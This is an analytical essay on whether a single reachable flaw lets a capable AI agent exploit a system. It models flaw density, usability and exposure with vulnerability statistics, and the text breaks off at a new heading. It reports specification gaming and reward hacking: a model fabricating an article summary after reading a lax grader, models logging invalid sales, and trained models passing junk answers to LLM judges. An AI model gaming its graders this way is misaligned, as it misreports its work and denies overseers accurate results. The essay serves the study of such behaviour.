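# Is one exploitable flaw enough? Weakest-link reasoning about capable AI agents

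## The dispute over one flaw or many

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. The term comes from research on AI agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and many of the best-known cases come from games and simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 1997. The computer scientist Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that copies and varies its best candidate solutions over many rounds, to look for software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number recording it sometimes grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored the landing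 as perfectly gentle.

Nobody would use that software to land a real aircraft, because the force in a real cable does not drop to zero when it gets too large. The dispute starts with this difference between simulators and the physical world. People make mistakes when they write simulators, and an agent that practises in one for long enough is likely to run into some of them. The physical world has no programmer and, in that sense, no bugs, so it may be wrong to infer from simulator exploits that capable agents will do anything similar in the physical world.

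Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, raise this doubt and answer it. They argue that the bug matters less than the designer's false belief about the system. An engineer who asks an agent to improve traffic flow may assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes. By contrast, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, explains that most examples come from simulations because only simulations give the machine exact rules, an exact goal and exact feedback. He thinks ambiguity protects most other systems for now, but not tax codes and financial systems, which are nearly as exact as a game. Both replies give good reason to think that real systems contain flaws, which few people doubt, but neither settles how much an agent could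 do with those flaws.

Specification gaming has moved beyond toy physics. In late 2025, the US standards agency NIST described how AI agents being tested on fixing bugs in real codebases searched the project's history for information about the later state of the code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their users would not want. In one, a model that has fallen short of its sales quota can reach it by logging invalid sales. Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. But the researchers created these opportunities deliberately and favoured exploits that take little skill. The results are therefore good evidence that models will use loopholes that are easy to find, but weak evidence about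 how many such loopholes exist outside the experiments.

### The argument and the objection

A flaw, or loophole, is any feature of a system or rule that allows an outcome its designers meant to prevent. An exploit is a sequence of actions that uses one or more flaws to get a result. Flaw density is the average number of flaws per unit of a system, such as per thousand lines of code. The doubt about simulators is a claim about flaw density. If flaw density is high in simulators and low elsewhere, exploits should be rare elsewhere.

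People who hold the weakest-link view reject that last step. They think that one reachable flaw suffices, so that average flaw density matters little. Spelled out for a capable agent, the argument needs five premises:

1. At least one flaw lies on a goal-relevant path, meaning a route of actions that leads from where the agent stands to what it is trying to achieve.
2. The agent finds that flaw and is able to trigger it.
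3. The agent can turn the flaw into the result it wants.
4. Using the flaw pays, after counting its cost, the risk of detection and the consequences of failure.
5. Nobody removes the flaw first.

A flaw is reachable if it lies on a goal-relevant path and the agent has the access and ability to find and trigger it. The slogan that one reachable flaw suffices therefore covers only the first two premises and assumes the other three. All five must also hold for the same flaw or chain of flaws, because a loophole that is easy to find doesn't help the agent if only a different one is worth using.

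When an agent learns by trial and error, whether it finds a flaw depends partly on what *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) calls exposure, which is how often the agent tries a given trick multiplied by how often the trick earns a reward. The premise that nobody removes the flaw first is easiest to defend for a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

The idea that one flaw is enough is older than the worry about AI. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" among nine arguments from the literature for the advantage of offence in cyber conflict. He illustrates it with a strong defending AI that has found and dealt with a million likely weaknesses and techniques, and a weaker attacking AI that knows of only a thousand. If one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker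 has a way in. Lohn adds that this assumes both AIs draw at random from the same pool of weaknesses and techniques. If the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no way in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a related argument about AI systems far more capable than people. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports their view that the safeguards on such a system must meet the standard of computer security and withstand every exotic case an intelligent adversary might exploit. Unlike in ordinary computer security, they argue, the adversary could be the system itself.

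The usability objection is that most real flaws are unusable in practice because exploiting them takes resources, risks detection and can't be undone. Someone who holds this view can accept that flaws are everywhere and that a capable agent will find plenty of them. They mainly deny the fourth premise, that using the flaw is worthwhile, and sometimes the third, that the agent can use it to produce the desired result. The doubt about simulators, by contrast, is about whether the flaw exists.

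Security researchers have made parts of the objection about human attackers. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags model an attacker who can gain at most L from a victim and has a probability p of being caught and fined F. If pF is greater than L, the attacker does not attack, however poor the defence is. With a fine of 20,000 and a one-in-ten chance of capture, the expected fine is 2,000, so an attack that would gain 1,000 is not worthwhile. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley have similarly argued that many attacks on ordinary internet users are unprofitable even where the flaw is real. About AI, Kraus objects that the system Yudkowsky and Soares imagine clears one obstacle after another, when success at each is far from guaranteed and people could make several of the obstacles harder.

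One difficulty in applying the security models to AI agents is that a fine deters only someone who minds paying it. Anyone using these models must therefore specify what an agent stands to lose, which may vary between agents. The concept of irreversibility applies more easily. Feldt's simulator restarted after every failed landing, whereas an agent acting on a live system may get only one attempt.

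The two positions could also both be true, since most flaws could be unusable while a single usable one is still enough. To defeat the weakest-link argument, the objector therefore has to show either that every flaw along the agent's path is unusable or that the usable ones are so few that the agent will probably miss them.

### Where the weakest link comes from

The phrase has a technical meaning in the economics of public goods, which are goods that a whole group shares, such as a flood barrier. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. If each person is responsible for one link of a chain, the group gets only the smallest contribution, which is the weakest-link rule. If any one person's success secures the prize for everybody,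 the group gets the largest contribution, which is the best-shot rule. With contributions x₁ to xₙ, the shared amount X is

- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ under the sum of efforts,
- min(x₁, …, xₙ) under the weakest link,
- max(x₁, …, xₙ) under the best shot.

Three people who contribute 9, 9 and 2 units thus produce 20, 2 or 9, depending on the rule.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the care of many programmers and administrators. He pictures a walled city. Its safety may depend on the total work that went into the wall, or on the height of the wall at its lowest point; or there may be several walls, of which only the highest matters. The rule makes a large difference to what happens as a team grows. Suppose that care costs some people more effort than others. Under the sum of efforts, a larger team makes for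 a more reliable system, because it is likelier to include somebody for whom care is cheap. Under the weakest link a larger team makes for a less reliable one, because it is likelier to include somebody for whom care is expensive, and that person sets the level for all. (If everybody is identical, Varian shows, the size of the team makes no difference to reliability in the weakest-link case.)

The weakest-link rule does not by itself involve an attacker. In Hirshleifer's chain, the weakest link breaks under load without anyone having to look for it. Applying the rule to security requires assuming that someone will find the weakest point and exploit it, which depends on the attacker's knowledge and motives. Varian adds an attacker only at the end of his paper, and there the result depends on incentives. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives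 up, and the defender does just enough to deter an attack.

The arrangement of the defences also matters. Fultz and Grossklags describe a weakest-link case in which an intruder can enter a private network through one weak password. A censor who wants to suppress a document is in the opposite position, because a single surviving copy defeats the effort. Layered defences resemble Varian's several walls. As Lohn notes, an intruder may have to get past a firewall, then install software without setting off the antivirus program, then move data without alerting a system that watches for odd behaviour, and a mistake at any stage can end the attack. Sometimes one flaw is enough, as with Heartbleed, a vulnerability that let attackers read other people's private data because websites had to let users reach the servers that held everybody's information. Where there are more layers, the agent needs a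 way through each of them, so "one flaw" has to mean one complete path.

The argument about AI takes its standard of proof from computer security. *AI safety mindset*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), says that a bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer has to find a design that withstands every attack within an opponent's reach. The failure of all attacks so far is only probabilistic evidence that the next will fail too. The article grants that the analogy is imperfect, since an AI system that turned out as intended would not be an adversary. The similarity it claims is that a powerful search for high scores can expose a mistake whether or not anyone means harm. Feldt's case supports that claim, but it doesn't show an opponent planning around the defender's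 next repair, because an evolutionary algorithm does no such planning. Whether an AI agent does has to be established for each agent.

### Three ways of counting

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the number of flaws a system has, the number an agent can reach and the number worth using as the same quantity. For example, in a talk reported in Schneier on Security's *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), Schneier described loopholes as the tax code's vulnerabilities and tax avoidance strategies as its exploits.

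Imagine a tax code of 1,000 pages with 200 loopholes, a flaw density of 0.2 per page. Most of the loopholes concern oil wells, shipping lines or foreign trusts, so the owner of a small café can't use them. Suppose five apply to the café and an ordinary accountant would spot them. Those five are the reachable flaws. The accountant charges €2,000 to set up a scheme using any one of them, and three would save less than that. A fourth would save more, but it would probably bring an audit and a penalty larger than the saving. That leaves one usable exploit, meaning one that is still worth using after accounting for its cost, the risk of detection and the consequences of failure.

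The weakest-link argument only just succeeds for the café owner. If the remaining scheme also invited an audit, the 200 loopholes would be worth nothing to the café. A multinational company with subsidiaries in thirty countries may be able to use dozens of loopholes in the same code, at the same density of 0.2 flaws per page. Flaw density depends only on the code, while the other two counts depend on who is reading it and what they want. This is a reason to be wary of comparing simulators with the real world by flaw density alone.

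European software law already distinguishes between flaws that exist, flaws that are reachable, and flaws that have been exploited. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not require products to have zero vulnerabilities. Whether a flaw was reachable in the product as shipped is a separate question under the Act, and one of the Act's duties begins only when a flaw is exploited.

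The last count can also change while the system stays the same. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that much of the cost of building an exploit is fixed. An attacker must take the software apart, build the exploit and check that it works, whether the program has a hundred users or a hundred million. Attackers have therefore concentrated on widely used systems, where the return justifies the cost. AI agents that do this work cheaply would make obscure and badly maintained software worth attacking too. In the café's case, if the accountant's fee fell from €2,000 to €20, the three schemes that had saved too little could all become worth using, even though the tax code had not changed.

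## The chance that at least one flaw lies on the agent's path

The weakest-link argument first assumes that at least one flaw lies on a path relevant to the agent's goal. People can rarely count all the flaws in a large system, so in practice this is a claim about probability. The effect of flaw density on that probability depends on the average number of usable flaws per path.

### From an average to a probability

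Divide the agent's path into n equal units, such as lines of code, and suppose that each unit has a probability p of containing a flaw the agent can use. The chance that a particular unit has no such flaw is 1 − p. If the units are independent, meaning that a flaw in one makes a flaw in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one usable flaw is therefore

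- P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, 1 − p is very close to e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np). The product np is the average number of usable flaws on a path of that length. Writing λ (lambda) for this average gives

- P(at least one) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ),
- λ = flaw density × size of the path × share of flaws that are usable.

A flaw counts as usable here only if it also satisfies the argument's premises about whether the agent finds it, can use it to get a result, and gains from doing so. A smaller share of flaws is usable if an exploit needs several in sequence.

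There may be no usable flaw in a particular case even if the average is one. The café owner had one usable scheme among 200 loopholes, or 0.5%. If each loophole independently had a 0.5% chance of being usable by any given small business, about 37% of small businesses would have no usable scheme.

In a 2019 column for the computing association USENIX, the security researcher Dan Geer gives a figure of about 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, which he attributes to Chris Wysopal of Veracode, a company that scans code for security problems. At that density, a million lines hold about 100 vulnerabilities. If 1% of them are usable, the expected number of usable vulnerabilities, λ, is 1, and the chance of at least one usable vulnerability is 63%. Cutting the density to a tenth lowers that chance to about 10%. If 20% are usable, λ is 20, and the same cut leaves a chance of 86%.

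| Average number of usable flaws (λ) | Chance of at least one | Chance after a tenfold cut in density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 99% |

When λ is far below 1, the chance is almost equal to λ, so halving the density roughly halves the chance. A small cut in density, say 10%, lowers the chance most when λ is near 1, where it takes off about four percentage points. At λ = 20, the same cut makes no measurable difference. Density stops mattering when λ would stay well above 1 even after the largest cut defenders could realistically make. People who say that average flaw density matters little are therefore making a claim about the size of λ, and they need evidence for it.

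The same is true of the usability objection. The density of flaws and the share that are usable are multiplied together, so cutting the usable share to a tenth has the same effect as removing nine-tenths of the flaws. To keep the chance below 5%, λ has to be no more than about 0.05. In a system with 100 vulnerabilities, each can have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being usable. The claim that most real flaws are unusable is far weaker than this. Even if each of the 100 has a 99% chance of being unusable, there is a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw lies on the agent's path.

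Geer's column contains two figures that could stand in for the usable share. He assumed that attackers turn one vulnerability in 200 into a working exploit, which makes λ 0.5 and the chance 39% in the worked example. He also reported a count by Brian Martin of Risk Based Security, in which 5.8% of 199,311 very serious vulnerabilities had a public exploit, a private exploit or a proof of concept. In the same example, that share makes λ 5.8 and the chance 99.7%.

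Neither figure is quite the right measure. Martin's sample includes only the most severe vulnerabilities, and the existence of an exploit doesn't show that using it would be worthwhile. But Geer cites the security researcher Dave Aitel's view that people who can weaponise vulnerabilities are the scarce resource. If Aitel is right, the share of flaws exploited in the past partly reflects a shortage of labour, and an agent that can do this work itself could exploit more of the same flaws.

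Geer also estimated how many exploits new software makes possible. He assumed 100 billion new lines of code a year, with 40 flaws of all kinds per thousand lines. Wysopal's figure implies that 0.25% of flaws are vulnerabilities, which Geer rounded up to 1%. He then applied his share of one in 200 and supposed that half of the resulting exploits come to public attention. The result is 100,000 new exploits a year, or one for every million lines. At that rate, a Ford F-150 pickup with 150 million lines of code would have about 150, and a Boeing 787 with 7 million lines would have about seven. Geer calls the aircraft estimate naive. It assumes that an airliner's software has the same density of flaws as new software in general.

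### What an average hides

The density of flaws can vary greatly within a single product. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares programming languages in Google's Android operating system. Code in the older languages C and C++ has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, meaning errors that let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. For Rust, a newer language designed to prevent such errors, the estimate is 0.2 per million lines. That estimate is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, and Google caught the flaw before release. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the difference is clearly very large.

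If 1% of these vulnerabilities are usable, a million lines of C and C++ have λ = 10, and a usable flaw is nearly certain. A million lines of Rust have λ = 0.002, and the chance of a usable flaw is 0.2%. So a large enough cut in density does defeat the weakest-link argument for this class of flaw. But memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025.

Few real paths run only through new code. The λ of a whole path is the sum of the λs of its parts. Suppose engineers rewrite nine-tenths of the million lines in Rust and leave 100,000 lines in C++. The path still has a λ of about 1, almost all of it from the C++, which gives a 63% chance of a usable flaw. The part of the path with the most usable flaws dominates the total, and in this sense it is the weakest link.

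Flaws also cluster in software that a single company maintains. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find bugs in twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers also counted the vulnerabilities in each component that Microsoft fixed in later updates. The counts ranged from 0 to 48 and bore little relation to size. The driver for the default file system had 48 fixes in about 4,500 functions, while the central kernel program had 20 in about 35,000, so the driver had nearly twenty times as many fixes per function.

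The agents found bugs in all twelve components, including the licensing driver, the only one with no fixes on the list. A count of known flaws depends partly on how hard people have looked, so a count of zero is weak evidence that λ is zero. However, the benchmark accepts any qualifying crash that an ordinary user's program can cause, even one that only stops the machine. The results are therefore better evidence of how many flaws exist than of how many are usable.

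Whether clustering protects a system depends on how much choice the agent has. A group of ten systems that each have λ = 1 has the same average λ as a group in which one system has λ = 10 and the other nine have no usable flaws.

| Systems the agent can try | λ = 1 in each of the ten | λ = 10 in one, 0 in nine |
|---|---|---|
| One, picked at random | 63% | 10% |
| Three, picked at random | 95% | 30% |
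| All ten | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the clustered group, an agent confined to one system has only a one-in-ten chance of landing on the bad one, so the average overstates the danger. An agent that can try all ten systems faces a total λ of 10 in either group, so the spread of flaws no longer matters and the average understates the danger.

Feldt's evolutionary algorithm could exploit only the simulator it ran in, whereas an agent with internet access and a broadly stated goal may have many routes to that goal. If it has a hundred separate routes with λ = 0.05 each, the total is 5, which gives a 99% chance of at least one usable flaw, even though each route alone has about a 95% chance of having none. Low flaw density in the real world therefore doesn't show that exploits will be rare there. But an agent whose goal requires getting into one particular bank is much more confined, so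 the density of flaws in that bank's systems matters a great deal.

Free choice has this effect only if every route leads to the goal and the agent can search them all. Exposure partly measures how often an agent tries a route, and this may rule out some routes that exist in theory. The routes must also differ. If ten companies run identical copies of one program, they all have the same flaws, so the total λ is 1 rather than 10, and the agent's chance stays at 63%.

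### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that whether one flaw is usable doesn't depend on whether the others are. Identical copies violate this assumption, and so do the many flaws that share an obstacle. Suppose that all 100 vulnerabilities in the worked example sit behind the same login, and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of obtaining a password that would make 10% of them usable. On average 1% of the vulnerabilities are still usable, so λ still averages 1. But nine times out of ten the agent can't use any of them, so its chance of having at least one usable flaw is about 10%, compared with 63% under independence.

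A shared obstacle of this kind always lowers the chance below what the formula gives for the same average. If ten systems all rely on that one login, being free to choose among them doesn't help the agent either. This is a weakness in the simple version of the weakest-link argument, which tends to treat many flaws as many separate chances.

Android's memory allocator, the component that hands out memory to programs, is a defence of this kind. Vander Stoep reports that it made the one Rust flaw impossible to exploit. The allocator places forbidden zones next to certain blocks of memory, so a program that writes past the end of one of those blocks crashes immediately. A defence like this can disable many similar flaws on every device that uses it, but a way around it could make many flaws usable at once. Anyone applying the formula should first identify which obstacles the flaws share, then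 calculate the chance separately for the cases in which the agent does and does not get past them.

### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

All the numbers so far depend on density estimates, and security researchers have long disagreed about whether software contains few vulnerabilities or a practically endless supply. The best-known version of this dispute is about whether US intelligence agencies should disclose the vulnerabilities they discover or keep them for attacks. Schneier (2014) argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* that the answer depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, each fix makes software noticeably safer and may eliminate a vulnerability that another country was keeping for attacks. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese researchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find does little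 to stop Chinese attacks.

Vulnerabilities seemed plentiful to Schneier, but some seemed much easier to find than others. His evidence was Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years until two researchers discovered it independently within two days of each other. If people tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, repairing a flaw is worth more than the total number of flaws would suggest. But Heartbleed is a single, striking case, and *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Such a low rate is consistent with a plentiful supply of flaws, but also with a small supply in which the privately held zero-days happen to be the ones that are hard to find.

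Geer (2015) wrote in *The Undiscovered* that removing one vulnerability is a real improvement if there are six, but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. In the formula, if 20% are usable, going from six to five lowers the chance of at least one usable flaw from 70% to 63%. With six thousand, λ is 1,200, and removing one leaves the chance at effectively 100%. Geer leaned towards the view that they are scarce. He had proposed that the US government buy up the world's supply of vulnerabilities and have them all repaired, which could work only if there were not too many.

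Geer also suggested estimating the number of flaws in a program with a method from wildlife biology. To estimate the number of frogs in a pond, a biologist catches 41, bands and releases them, and later catches 62, of which six have bands. If the same share of the whole pond is banded, there are 41 × 62 ÷ 6 ≈ 424 frogs. (A corrected version of the formula, which Geer recommends, gives 377.) Two teams looking for flaws in the same program could use the overlap between their lists in the same way.

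The method assumes that all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find, but some are easier than others. When two teams both find the easy ones, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of the total is too low. Geer discusses ways to reduce the problem, such as grouping flaws by difficulty. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the method fails for fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks), because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability and because the two searches are not statistically independent. The independence assumption therefore fails both for whether flaws are usable and for whether searchers find them.

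The blog Errata Security gave a third answer, that vulnerabilities are sparse but there is an enormous amount of code. Researchers have examined a few critical projects, such as the encryption library OpenSSL and the browser Chrome, so thoroughly that each further repair there makes a difference. The rest of the world's software is vast and changes faster than anyone can check it. The blog's evidence is prices. Attackers could once get Windows vulnerabilities for almost nothing, whereas an iPhone flaw had become worth a million dollars. Prices also depend on demand and on how hard an exploit is to build, so they measure the number of flaws only indirectly. The distinction is still useful. In the formula, it means a low density multiplied by an enormous size, and which of the two matters depends on whether the agent has to go through Chrome or can avoid it.

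### Does another one always remain?

Spring defends the strongest version of the view that vulnerabilities are plentiful, which is that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered ones. The argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a general method could label every state that any program passes through, on any input, as secure or insecure. To label them all, it would have to determine whether the list of states ever ends, and therefore whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, so no general method for listing insecure states can exist either. Spring also appeals to Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

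Spring argues that checking every state of a program is impractical, even though real computers have finite memory and it is possible in principle. The number of possible states for a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has more than eight billion digits. Even if engineers could reduce every kilobyte to a single logical statement, the number of combinations left to check would have more than a million digits. A program connected to a network can also keep receiving new input indefinitely, so Spring considers the infinite model better.

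The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. Even if no method can find the insecure states of every program, some programs may have none, just as we can tell whether some particular programs stop despite the halting problem. A program can also have a huge number of states without any of them being insecure, and a single proof can cover them all. Spring describes cases of this kind. Microsoft has used formally verified code to read incoming network data in part of Windows, which rules out many sorts of error there, and a US defence project used deliberately limited programming languages to build safer aviation software. Spring replies that such components usually interact with ordinary code, and that a perfect implementation of a bad design is still vulnerable.

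The theory does support the claim that nobody should expect to certify an ordinary large system as free of flaws, which in the formula means showing that λ is exactly zero. But the weakest-link argument needs λ to be large, or at least not tiny, and the theory doesn't establish how large λ is. Even if the supply of flaws is endless, almost all of them might cost more to find than they are worth. Spring leaves open whether defenders could push the attacker's costs that high.

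Mozilla argued the opposite in *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026 after an AI model helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last hope to find them all. Its reasons were that people designed Firefox in modules they could understand, and that the model had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can get fixes to users quickly.

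A finite supply of vulnerabilities can still be large. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, argued on the blog daniel.haxx.se (2026) that if the tools were close to finding every vulnerability, they should soon find only recently introduced ones. In April 2026 the age of newly found vulnerabilities in curl had not begun to fall, and the maintainer concluded, "We are not close". Wider records suggest the same. Lbath and colleagues found that, among bugs of known age, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in 2026 as in 2025.

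Firefox had still not run out of vulnerabilities to find by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), and the October release fixed 167, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The October figure is hard to compare with older ones because Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, where it used to group them (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). A surge in searching would also raise the number of finds for a while, even if the supply were running down. The evidence so far rules out a supply that was nearly exhausted in 2026, but it doesn't show whether the supply is endless or just large.

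For an agent looking for one way in, differences in how many flaws projects remove may matter more than the answer to that question. Aas (2026) guesses that projects with the means and the motivation may remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, while nearly all of the projects that lack them will be extremely vulnerable. Suppose ten projects each start with λ = 1, and nine remove 95% of their vulnerabilities while one removes none. An agent limited to one randomly chosen project would then have an 11% chance of a usable flaw, down from 63%. An agent that could try all ten would still have a 77% chance, mostly because of the project that removed none.

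## Which flaws an agent finds

An agent must find a usable flaw on its path before it can exploit the flaw. It can do so by trial and error, repeating whatever earns a reward, or by reading about the system and working out where it is weak. Many agents do both, but it helps to separate the two methods because they can find different flaws. An agent that only reads the documentation may miss a flaw it would have hit within a thousand tries, while trial and error may never turn up a flaw that is obvious from the source code.

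### Trial and error, and reading

Feldt's evolutionary algorithm found its flaw by trial and error, without any information about how the simulator stored numbers. Reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to train language models, also works by trial and error. The model produces many responses to a task, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model never produces a trick, the trick earns no reward, so training cannot strengthen it.

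An agent can find a flaw much more quickly by reading the scoring code than by learning from reward. In one setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, the agent has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring program, which checked little more than whether every task had an answer in the right format. The model then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. It looked at the code only once and didn't need any reward during the task to learn the trick.

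Greater ability has mixed effects on finding flaws by trial and error. A more capable model can produce a wider range of behaviour, which gives training more tricks to reward. But it also completes more tasks honestly, and a trick adds less reward where honest work already succeeds. Greater ability more clearly helps a model find flaws by reading, since a model that can't follow a scoring program can't see what is wrong with it. Rogero (2026) says in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways. That describes the kind of flaw they can exploit, but not how often they look for one.

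### Exposure

The most detailed evidence on trial and error comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found*. Its researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. Developers use such judges when a simple rule can't check the answer. Some judges can accept junk, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare statement that the answer is correct. Earlier work had measured how often judges accept such answers, but not which kind of junk a model would learn to produce.

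The researchers expected this to depend on exposure, which they calculated from two numbers. A pattern's propensity is the share of the model's responses that consist of that pattern before the training begins. The judge's false-positive rate for the pattern is the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Each training step used 256 responses, so

- exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

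Exposure is the number of rewarded responses of a given kind to expect per step at the start of a run. In one run, the starting model claimed in 2.13% of its responses that its advanced methods had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, giving an exposure of 3.3. In only 0.59% of responses, the model offered an empty explanation of why its answer was correct. The judge accepted that on 90% of problems, but the exposure was only about 1.4. The model exploited the claim about advanced methods first, even though the judge accepted the empty explanation on more problems.

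On its own, this model produced junk matching any of the study's 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by briefly training the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by junk. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. How often the model produced a pattern therefore did not depend on how easily a judge accepted it.

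The study had 36 main runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that fit it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. In 5 of them, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

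The researchers then wrote down predictions for ten more runs before starting them. In six runs, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs that ranked differently by exposure than by one of its two factors. In the other four runs, they masked one pattern, so a rule rejected it whatever the judge decided.

| Runs | Runs with exploitation | Exposure picked the first flaw | False-positive rate alone did | Propensity alone did |
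|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two patterns seeded | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One pattern masked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In two of the masked runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, and the model exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the model had exploited in the original run, and it switched to a different one with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. The only wrong prediction was for a pattern that the judge accepted on 30% of problems. The judge also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, so the pattern was hardly better than an honest attempt. Exposure counts rewards but doesn't measure how much they exceed what the model would have earned anyway.

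#### Flaws that the model never exploited

The unseeded control runs are a problem for a simple version of the weakest-link argument. The researchers trained three models without any junk in their examples, against the judge that was easiest to fool. This judge accepted the empty explanation on 90% of problems, yet none of the models exploited it, or any other pattern, within 300 steps. All three matching seeded runs led to exploitation, although they used the same judge, with the same flaws.

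Finding a flaw a few times by chance would probably not have been enough either. In a separate unseeded run against another weak judge, the model produced junk five times in 76,800 responses and did not learn to produce it regularly. In the main runs, the model had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times for each pattern before it counted as exploited. A model that learns only from rewards has to come across the same flaw repeatedly, unlike a network intruder, who can use a way in after finding it once.

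However, the judge's average quality was a poor guide to safety, which is close to what the weakest-link view predicts about averages. On the model's ordinary answers, the kind people normally test, one judge was 97.9% accurate, while the model it was built from, also used as a judge, was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the more accurate judge was exploited in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

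#### Why hard problems matter

In the main runs, models exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the starting model solved about 17% of the time. The reason lies in the training method, called GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same problem. There were eight responses per problem here. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response gets an advantage, or push towards being repeated, of

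- √(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted around 64%, which gave an advantage of about 0.7. An accepted junk response therefore counted roughly 2.6 times as much on a hard problem, where it was often the only accepted response in its group.

Exposure predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. In six runs a different pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses use a trick that works 60% of the time, a trick that works 90% of the time has an advantage, provided the model still produces it now and then. So the model may end up exploiting the worst flaw even if it starts with a more exposed one.

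These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and from problems whose answers are whole numbers. In the main runs, about a quarter of the seeding examples were junk, far more than in ordinary training data. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three models. A larger model might invent tricks outside the 14 patterns. The study is good evidence that exposure decides which of several known flaws a learner exploits first, but it can't show how often a capable model would produce a useful trick unprompted.

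### When exploitation takes over

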